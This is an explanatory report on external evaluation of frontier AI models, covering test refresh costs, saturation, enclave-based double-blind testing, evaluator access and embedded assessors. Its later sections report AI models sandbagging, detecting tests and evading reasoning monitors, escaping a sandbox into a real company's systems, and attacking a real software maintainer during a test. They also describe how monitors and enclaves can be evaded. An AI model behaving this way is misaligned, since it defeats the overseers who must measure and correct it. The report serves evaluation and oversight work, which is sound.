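If 30% of drafts fail the checks, as in SWE-bench Pro, the body has to commission nearly 4,300 drafts. At eight hours to write and check each one, that is about 34,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 20 people.

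| Plan | New items a year | Drafts | Hours per draft | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items per field, a quarter replaced each quarter | 3,000 | 4,300 | 8 | 20 |
| 1,000 items per field, all replaced each quarter | 12,000 | 17,100 | 8 | 81 |
| 100 long tasks per field, a quarter replaced each quarter | 300 | 430 | 80 | 20 |

The last plan is closer to how evaluators test dangerous skills, which uses fewer tasks that each take much longer to build. But with only 100 tasks, the margin for a single model is almost 14 points, so the body would need to set a very cautious pass mark or spend several times as much on tasks.

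These figures leave out the first set of items, the reserve and the staff who run the tests. The hours per draft are guesses, and doubling them would double the staff needed. An organisation funded by the largest AI developers could still afford 20 to 80 people, but it may be harder to find that many specialists who don't work for those developers.

### When models get everything right

A test also stops being useful when it saturates, meaning that the best models all score too high for the results to distinguish them. This happened to Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version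 and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier AI. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

Leaked problems are an unlikely explanation. Epoch had shared 28 of Tier 4's 48 problems with OpenAI and held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of those held back, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that this 30-point difference was not statistically significant. With so few problems, comparing scores on the shared and held-back problems can detect only very large leaks.

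A private test can still wear out as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks and found more saturation in older tests, less in larger ones, and no sign that hiding the test data prevented saturation. Larger tests last longer partly because they can still distinguish between models with close scores.

The effect of saturation on a safety test depends on what the standards body needs to learn from the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. If the body only needs to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a score of 100% is enough. But it can't show how far past the threshold the model is, or whether its successor is more dangerous. If every new model crosses the threshold, the body learns nothing more from the test and needs a harder one.

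A test can last longer if it uses problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AI systems scored zero. The problems are public, but there were no answers to leak when the test began. Once someone publishes a solution to a problem, that problem is of little further use.

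Few other fields have open problems whose answers a computer can check so reliably, so a body that tests biology or deception has to write harder items itself. After the rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, it can't assume that items hard enough for this year will be hard enough for next year. It should have much harder ones ready well before it needs them.

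## How to run a private test on a model the tester does not hold

NIST can keep its face recognition photographs secret because developers send it their software. Developers of the most capable AI models are much less willing to hand over their weights, so a testing body usually has to send its questions to the model. If it uses the developer's ordinary interface, the questions arrive on the developer's servers as readable text. If the developer sends the weights instead, the body can test in private, but anyone who breaks into the body's computers could steal a model that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train.

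In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe a mutual privacy problem, in which the developer wants to hide something the evaluator needs and the evaluator wants to hide something the developer needs. Developers want to protect their weights, the model's architecture, their training methods and the details of their safeguards. Evaluators may need some of this information, and they need to know at least which version of the model they are testing. They also want to protect their questions and sometimes their scoring methods. A leak of questions about weapons could be dangerous in itself.

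An evaluator may try to extract instructions for making a pathogen, which would normally get a user banned, so the developer may want assurance that the testing stays within agreed limits. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the test, but watching reveals the questions, which the developer doesn't strictly need.

### Who has to trust whom

An evaluator who tests a model through its ordinary interface has to trust the developer not to keep the questions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, did not rely on that trust to protect their fully private set and tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" one.

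Some developers promise certain customers that they won't log anything. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether developers extend this promise to outside evaluators, or whether anyone could check that they keep it. A developer can also break such a promise by accident, for example if an engineer turns on logging to investigate a fault and forgets to turn it off.

An evaluator with its own copy of a model's weights can keep its test questions private, which is how people test open-weight models. Developers of closed models almost never give evaluators a copy. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

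Evaluators can also test the model on the developer's premises. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer this option in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* because it gives the most control over who can reach the weights, although they expect governments to resist foreign inspectors for fear of espionage. A secure room protects the weights much better than the test questions, since the evaluator has to type the questions into the developer's machine. The two sides could instead buy a new machine together, run the test on it offline while staff from both watch, and destroy its drives afterwards. This would be slow and expensive, but it wouldn't need any new technology.

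Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the test. Developers would have to give up some control to it, and both sides would have to trust it to be honest and secure. With a secure enclave, they would mostly have to trust hardware and software instead of an organisation.

| Method | What the evaluator has to trust | What the developer has to trust |
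|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The developer won't log the questions or train on them | Very little, as the evaluator sees what any user sees |
| Promise to keep no logs | The developer keeps the promise and makes no mistakes | Very little, though it can no longer review what the evaluator did |
| Evaluator's own copy | The developer sent the right weights | The evaluator's staff and computer security |
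| Secure room at the developer | The developer's machines don't record the questions | The evaluator's staff don't take anything away |
| Neutral intermediary | The intermediary | The intermediary |
| Secure enclave | The chip makers, the host and the approved software | The chip makers, the host and the approved software |

Evaluators have usually had to accept one of the first two methods, because testing is voluntary and a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse to take part. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written legal requirement could give evaluators too much power and put model weights at risk.

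### Hashed answer keys

A less demanding approach is to publish the questions and hide only the answers, using a hash function. This function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them, and *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) applies the method to tests of dangerous knowledge.

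In his scheme, experts write questions and hash each answer together with the text of its question, so that an attacker has to start afresh on every question. An auditor sends each question, without its answer, to the other experts, who hash their own answers. The auditor drops any question that has too few answers or whose hashes disagree, then publishes the rest with the hashed answers. The auditor never sees a readable answer. Anyone can test a model by hashing its answers and checking whether they match the published hashes.

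The hashes don't protect answers that an attacker can guess. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. At that speed, a yes-or-no answer takes at most two minutes to find. If the answer is one of 10,000 known chemicals, trying them all takes about a week on one core, or about 100 minutes on 100 cores. A language model can shorten the search by ranking the most likely candidates first.

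The answers also have to match exactly, because even "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" produce unrelated hashes. The method therefore can't grade an essay or an attempt to break into a computer. For a testing body, the bigger drawback is that developers can read every question, get an expert to answer it and train on the result. Hashed answers can help keep dangerous knowledge from the public, but they do little to prevent contamination.

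### How an enclave works

An enclave protects the questions as well. According to Trask and colleagues, the chip manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

Whenever an enclave starts, the chip generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Data centre staff who read the memory directly would find only encrypted data.

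Encryption does little to protect the questions if the software inside the enclave copies them elsewhere, so each side needs to know what that software is. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing control to it. The chip then signs the full set of hashes to produce the attestation. If the evaluator expects the test program's hash to begin with 7f3a but the attestation shows 91c2, somebody has changed the program, and the evaluator should not send the questions.

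The evaluator also sends a random number that must appear in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The evaluator uses this key to set up an encrypted connection to that enclave.

A matching hash shows that the software is what the evaluator expected, but the evaluator still has to know what that software does. The source code should therefore be public, and anyone who builds the program from it should get a file with the same hash. If somebody has substituted a different program, a single honest person can expose the fraud by building from the public code and comparing hashes. This doesn't work for the lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, because the manufacturer keeps their code secret. However, every customer gets the same firmware, so the operator can't alter it to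 target one evaluator.

Two parties can use the enclave to run a computation on their secrets without showing them to each other. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each checks that the enclave is running that program and then sends in the size of their fortune.

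A model test is harder to arrange because the code that runs the model and the evaluator's scoring code may both contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an approved list. For example, a developer can hide the order in which its model adds and multiplies arrays of numbers. The hidden code may do that arithmetic but may not open a network connection, so it can't send the questions out by itself, even though the evaluator can't read it.

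A full test then goes like this:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. Its only extra power is that it can switch the enclave off.
3. Both sides request attestations and check them.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange a fake model or fake questions to practise with.
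5. Both upload their real material and their code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, checks the enclave's confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and gives its approval.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

The list of approved functions stops secrets from leaking, but it doesn't guarantee an honest test. A developer could use ordinary arithmetic to make the model refuse more often when a prompt looks like a safety test, and hide the code that does this from the evaluator.

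The results could also leak the test questions. If the developer receives 1,000 separate pass-or-fail marks, code that it hid in the enclave could in principle manipulate the marks to encode 1,000 bits of the questions, whereas a single overall pass or fail carries only one bit. The limits on feedback that protect a test from overfitting therefore also protect it from this kind of leak.

### The Gemini pilot

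On 27 August 2026, Google announced the first double-blind evaluation of a commercial developer's proprietary model, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, fast model older than the Gemini 3 family. It underwent two tests, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is a non-profit, and PySyft is its software for uploading material and approving code.

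The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first test with prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, which are meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate's reserve, so no model had processed them before. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The enclave ran in Google's cloud on a machine with one 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chip and an Intel processor that encrypted the rest of the machine's memory. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff judge them.

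*Double Blind Evals*, the technical paper on the pilot, reports that the procedure worked. It gives no scores for either test and doesn't say how many prompts the evaluators used, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not the model's safety. The paper's figure of less than 5% for computing overhead comes from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, the chip's maker, and was not measured in the pilot.

Isaac and colleagues wrote in August that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts, but the technical paper qualifies this claim. Part of Google's code for running Gemini used proprietary functions, and replacing them with open ones would have been too much work for a pilot. Nobody outside Google could therefore inspect all the code or restrict it to approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The operating system's source code is open, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy because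 each build also uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation.

Google was therefore the developer, the host and part of the checking process. Enclaves are supposed to be safe as long as the host and the chip maker don't conspire, which is most reassuring when the host has no stake in the test. Here the host wanted its model to do well, and some of its code ran unseen next to the questions. Half of the paper's 30 writers list Google as an affiliation, although they were open about these weaknesses.

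Even so, the pilot protected the prompts much better than an ordinary promise would have. Questions are most likely to leak by accident, through routine logging, and an enclave makes that much harder because the data outside it is encrypted. To steal AVERI's prompts, someone at Google would probably have had to write code for the purpose and slip it into the enclave. AVERI could reasonably take that risk with part of a reserve, but a government agency should demand more before uploading a classified test of nuclear knowledge.

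The pilot was also a big advance on a 2024 trial, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined worked on the trial with Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret test. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would be unacceptable for a secret model.

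| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, secret |
| Test material | Five rows of a public dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts, and a separate private set from Singapore |
| Graphics chips | H100 | One H100 |
| Host | Microsoft's cloud | Google's cloud |
| Could the evaluator see the architecture? | Yes | The developer could hide it |

The earlier trial was better in one respect, because Microsoft owned neither the model nor the test.

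The 2024 partners needed 28 minutes to agree on a computation and run it, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. Two years later, legal agreements and code review were still the main delay. This matters for elicitation, in which a tester may try many prompts, tools and settings. If 50 of those changes each needed a 28-minute approval, approvals would take about 23 hours. The two sides can avoid most of this by approving a flexible program once and letting the evaluator change only the program's input data.

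Secrecy also makes it harder for the developer to help. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that it could have helped the evaluator METR, then called ARC, find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods. In a double-blind test, the developer may not find out that a tool is failing on every question. The evaluator should therefore rehearse the full test with practice items that both sides can see.

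### If someone breaks the enclave

An enclave's guarantees depend on the secrets in its chip. If those secrets leak, or the manufacturer loses control of the keys it uses to certify its chips, an attacker could forge attestations and pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. Both sides would upload their secrets to it, and neither would notice, because the forged attestation would pass every check.

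Attackers may be able to break into a secure chip without the manufacturer's keys. Earlier secure chips were vulnerable to fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip until it makes revealing errors, and to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Tlaie and Farrell put side-channel attacks in the top tier of their threat scale, which covers attacks that only the best-resourced attackers, such as states, can carry out. But many such attacks are easier with physical access to the machine, so the risk depends partly on who owns the building it is in.

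If the developer hosts the enclave, the weights stay on its premises, but its staff could physically attack the hardware to reveal the questions. Hosting by the evaluator puts the weights at risk instead. A neutral host has less reason to steal the questions or the weights, but both sides then depend on its physical security. A standards body could require an independent data centre, or let both sides post observers at the developer's data centre.

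The evaluator can also limit the damage. If it draws 500 questions at random from a stock of 5,000, a successful attack on that run exposes only 10% of the stock. The developer, by contrast, has to upload the whole model, so it will probably insist on hosting the enclave itself, at least for its best models. The evaluator should therefore assume that some questions could leak when it chooses which to send.

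### Proof that it is the same model

A perfectly secure test is of little use if the developer then releases a different model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has a reason to swap versions, because the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one that sells best. *Double Blind Evals* does not address whether the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use.

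Part of the solution is for the enclave to hash the weights and include the hash in the signed results. The hash identifies the model without revealing anything useful about it, and if two tests have the same hash, they used the same weights. Tlaie and Farrell recommend checking the hash of a submitted model before testing it, so that nobody can substitute a tamer one. The hash should also cover the code that runs the model, because that code can change the answers too.

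Linking the fingerprint to the public service is harder. Customers see only answers, and the developer could give the testing body one file and serve another. The developer could prove the match most convincingly by running its public service in enclaves as well, so that the body could request an attestation at any time and compare fingerprints. That would mean changing thousands of machines. It would also create false alarms, because developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and even harmless compression gives a completely different fingerprint. The body should therefore ask for the exact version that will go on sale, and test again if the developer changes it.

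In the meantime, the body can compare behaviour. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 1,000 practice prompts in the enclave, and to 4% of the same number through the public service. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0076,

or about 0.8 points. A 2-point gap is therefore unlikely to be chance, and the body should ask for an explanation. If the public rate were 2.5%, the gap would be smaller than its standard error. Spot checks can catch a developer that releases a much less safe model, but not one that makes a small change.

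Differences in behaviour can also have innocent causes. The public service may add hidden instructions, filters, tools or a shorter time limit for reasoning, none of which would change the fingerprint of the weights. Many of these additions make the product safer, so a body that wants to judge the product has to put them in the enclave too. To test the worst that a thief could do with stolen weights, it should leave them out.

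### Speed and size

Measurements suggest that enclaves need not slow a test much. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with and without protection on one machine with eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. Protection usually reduced the text generated per second by 1 to 3% with well-configured software, but often by 30 to 40% with standard software. Both researchers work for a company that sells this technology, though they reported the unfavorable results too.

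The slowdown in an enclave comes mostly from communication between chips. An ordinary processor sends instructions to the graphics chip, and encrypting the link adds about 12 microseconds to each one. One model needed about 185 instructions for each step of writing text, so a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds took 6.8. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of instructions once and replaying it with a single command.

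The flaw-finding test described earlier needed 2,000 hours of a model's time. It would need 2,062 hours if the enclave cut speed by 3% and 3,077 if it cut speed by 35%, so poor configuration could add more than a thousand hours of computing.

Large models can also run in enclaves. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. The model ran on eight H200 chips in an enclave platform owned by Tinfoil, which published the results on its blog. Ordinary use took 6.7% longer than without protection. Recording the model's internal activity, which some evaluators need as well as its answers, took 33.4% longer, mainly because the recording tool prevented the software from replaying instructions.

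The largest models may not fit on one machine. Each B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a machine with eight of them has about 1.46 trillion bytes. At one byte per parameter, that is enough for a model with a trillion parameters and some working space. A model with 5 trillion parameters would need at least four such machines.

Asad and Grunseid explain why enclaves that span several machines would be harder to run, though they didn't measure any. Graphics chips in different machines normally exchange data directly through their network cards. Enclaves block this, so the data has to pass through the ordinary processors over encrypted links. Loading data over such a link was about 15 times slower than without encryption. The partners in the 2024 trial also worried that the timing of messages between many chips could reveal something about the model's design. Enclaves are practical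 for models that fit on one machine, but nobody seems to have shown that they work for a secret model that needs several.

### Agents that need the internet

Both parts of the Gemini pilot sent prompts to a model and judged its replies. Agents are harder to test because they may need to run programs, search the web and work for hours. An enclave keeps questions secret by controlling everything that leaves it, but an agent that uses a search engine sends parts of its task to an outside company. If a private question asks which of two obscure laboratories made a particular toxin, the agent's first search may reveal most of the question. If the developer runs the search engine, as Google does, it could learn the question.

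For many tasks, the evaluator can put the agent's environment inside the enclave. A hacking test can include the programs to attack and a small simulated network, and a research test can include a saved copy of a few million web pages. Both sides then have to approve much more software, and the evaluator has to make sure the copied pages don't contain the answers. This won't work for tasks that depend on live websites or other people, and the standards body should assume that any question it uses in such a test is no longer private.

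A skilled hacking agent placed inside the enclave might also attack the software meant to contain it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop this, because if a model altered its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. But they also explain that the chip signs hashes the software takes as it loads, and they warn that someone who gets in later could change the code after the enclave has shared its signed hash. An agent that found a flaw in the running software might do the same.

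UK AISI, the British institute that took part in the 2024 trial, announced on 1 October 2026 that it had tightened the security of its frontier tests but still had work to do. Tests run in enclaves still need such precautions. An evaluator that tests hacking agents should put the enclave on a network with no route to the internet, and monitor that network from a machine the agent can't reach.

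## What access an outside evaluator needs, and who grants it

An enclave can keep an evaluator's questions secret, but it doesn't determine how much of the model the evaluator can examine. Black-box access is often enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, since that takes only one clear success. It is rarely enough to show that a model can't, because a model can fail for many reasons, most of which aren't visible in its answers.

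### What each level of access adds

The lowest level is the public interface, which anyone can use once a model is on sale. Evaluators need it to see how the product behaves for customers, because the filters and hidden instructions around a model change its answers. They don't need a developer's permission for ordinary tests of this kind, or for tests of models whose weights anyone can download. METR is a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks three of its past assessments as having had no company involvement, all of Chinese DeepSeek or Qwen models. METR tested closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers.

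To judge whether a model is safe to release, an outside evaluator needs a version of it before the public interface opens. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both final launch candidates and early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. An early checkpoint gives the evaluator more time, but the finished model may be more capable.

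A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer it, and an attacker may find a way past the refusal. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer every request, however harmful. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists this version among evaluators' needs, along with a way to switch the other safeguards on and off. OpenAI has provided some of this access, giving its cybersecurity and biology testers models both with and without safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

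Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. Without the full text, an evaluator will struggle to tell a model that can't answer a question from one that is sandbagging, the testers' term for answering wrongly on purpose. OpenAI gave several organisations the full reasoning and reported that this let them identify cases they might otherwise have missed.

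Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Without it, an evaluator can't tell how dangerous a model would become if an attacker obtained its weights and trained it to cause harm. OpenAI ran this test itself before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. It asked outsiders to review the method rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment to repeat it. So permission to train a model is of limited use to an evaluator who can't afford the computing.

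An evaluator with access to the weights can also record the model's activations, the numbers computed inside it as it reads and writes. Without the activations, the evaluator can't rule out that the model recognised a test but didn't mention this in its written reasoning.

Training information covers the data, the practice tasks and what the developer rewarded. Without it, an evaluator can't tell whether training encouraged a bad habit or only hid it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that scheming can increase during training and then stop being visible if the model learns to word its reasoning innocently. An evaluator who tests only the finished model would see nothing wrong. The training data would also settle many arguments about contamination.

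Some claims are about the company rather than the model, and an evaluator needs access to the company's staff and documents to check them. If a developer says it monitors the AI agents working inside its own systems, an evaluator can't confirm this by questioning the model. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of its monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitors would probably miss it. METR considered the flaw very hard to find without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Documents alone can also help. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version of its risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

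### When a model fails a dangerous task

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a simulated company network and steal a file. The model makes 20 attempts and fails every time. Before calling it incapable, the evaluator has to rule out these explanations:

1. The test is broken. Perhaps the terminal crashed, or the network has no way in. A human expert should be able to complete the task in the same set-up.
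2. The grading program missed a success. The model may have stolen the file by a route that the program doesn't check.
3. The model refused, or started the job and then did it halfheartedly. The evaluator should repeat the test on the helpful-only version.
4. Twenty attempts were too few. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail 20 times in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%.
5. The model had the wrong tools, poor instructions or too little time. The developer's staff often know which set-up suits it.
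6. The model needed practice. A few hundred training examples might be enough to bring out the skill.
7. The model failed on purpose. The evaluator needs the full reasoning, and preferably the activations, to look for this.
8. The evaluator had a weaker version than the one the developer will sell.

An evaluator needs only black-box access to deal with a broken test, a grading mistake or too few attempts. The evaluator needs something from the developer to investigate the other explanations.

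An evaluator may need hundreds of attempts to show that a success rate is low. After *n* independent attempts with no successes, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). With 20 failures that limit is 14%, and a rate that high would give an attacker who keeps trying excellent odds. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 failures, or 600 hours of the model's time at two hours per attempt.

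Fine-tuning can reveal skill that a model didn't show in testing, whether it was short of practice or holding back. If its score rises from 0% to 60% after a small amount of training, it probably had most of the skill already. The evaluator has to train it on different tasks from those in the test, or the higher score may only reflect memory. UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate for this reason.

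Evaluators often run out of time before they finish such a list. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, and expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. In 2024, UK AISI planned to test in three increasingly deep rounds, where worrying results in one round would lead to the next. The first two rounds take one or two weeks each, and the last can take several more. The 30-day review that Hassabis proposed would leave between two days and about two weeks for the last round.

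UK AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much capability from a model as a determined attacker could. The evaluator in the example should therefore report what it tried as well as the result, because a testing body learns much more from "no success in 300 attempts, without safeguards, after fine-tuning" than from "incapable".

### Why secrecy doesn't hide a test

Keeping a test set private prevents a model from seeing the questions in advance, but the questions can still look like a test. In one common kind of hacking task, an agent must find a "flag" that the tester has hidden in a computer system. A model could recognise the test from the flag, or from a simulated company with only a dozen employees and no old email, because both are rare in real systems. Volkswagen's software similarly detected emissions tests from the conditions under which they were run.

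Recognition matters most in tests of behaviour. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share *h* of real situations, recognises a share *r* of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Then

measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − *r*)*h*.

If *h* is 10% and *r* is 80%, the evaluator measures 2%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the evaluator measures 0.5%, and the new model looks four times safer although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

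Developers can unintentionally make models more likely to detect evaluations. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during training meant only to improve its capabilities. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

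The UK institute ran into the same problem after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access and without the safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, and they said more often that they were being tested.

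The newer models may behave better, or they may only be better at spotting tests. The attack rate can't separate these explanations, but the models' reasoning can help. An evaluator can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. If the newer models attack less in both groups, test recognition probably isn't the whole explanation. The comparison fails if a model often recognises a test without mentioning it, and the GPT-6.2 Astra results are a reason to worry about that.

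An evaluator can also use a model's activations to check whether it recognises tests. Suppose the evaluator records activations during 1,000 obvious tests and 1,000 ordinary requests, and finds a pattern that distinguishes them. The evaluator can look for that pattern in runs where the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test. It can also weaken the pattern while the model works. If harmful actions then rise from 2% to 9%, the model's good score probably depended on recognising the test. Interfering with a model can make it behave worse for other reasons, so the evaluator should also weaken an unrelated pattern by the same amount and compare the results.

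A third option is to examine what a model did during real work. Developers now use their best models to write code and run experiments, and they keep records that outsiders can read only with the developer's permission.

### From the last version to the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products that anyone could use. Developers who allowed more access usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

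Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much an audit proves. At the lowest level, which they considered the best of existing practice, the auditor examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the second, which they recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They judged the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now, so even a generous access agreement leaves a developer some room to mislead its auditor.

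The gap narrowed in the following months. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

An incident in July strengthened the case for giving evaluators more access. During internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deception by AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on its model.

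METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. The visit grew from two days to six because they needed to clarify questions and fill gaps in their early drafts. They could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

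In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a developer with this kind of access.

### The terms of access

Contracts can undo much of the value of access by restricting what evaluators may publish. OpenAI's agreements with outside testers, excerpts of which it published in 2025, required testers to submit research publications for written approval and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Anthropic had similar power until recently. It had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, but readers know this only because METR published the terms.

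Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement in which METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and Anthropic can't veto them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees workspace and company equipment, and that it can still require the redaction of some sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

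OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors with narrower jobs:

- Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour.
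- Transluce, a non-profit, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar problems.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

The government institutes work under older, voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says the company was among the first to sign them.

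| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors | CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Governments run the institutes, but each developer decides whether to sign |
| How deep is the access? | Employee-like | Selected models, records and staff, within an agreed scope | Varies by agreement and test |
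| How long does it last? | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Varies by test |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment | Transluce takes none, but OpenAI covers its computing | Governments |
| Who can cut or delay the report? | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can seek redactions and delays | Depends on the agreement |
| Does access survive a bad finding? | No outside authority guarantees it | Transluce can appeal to a board committee, but OpenAI decides on extra access | A developer can stop cooperating |

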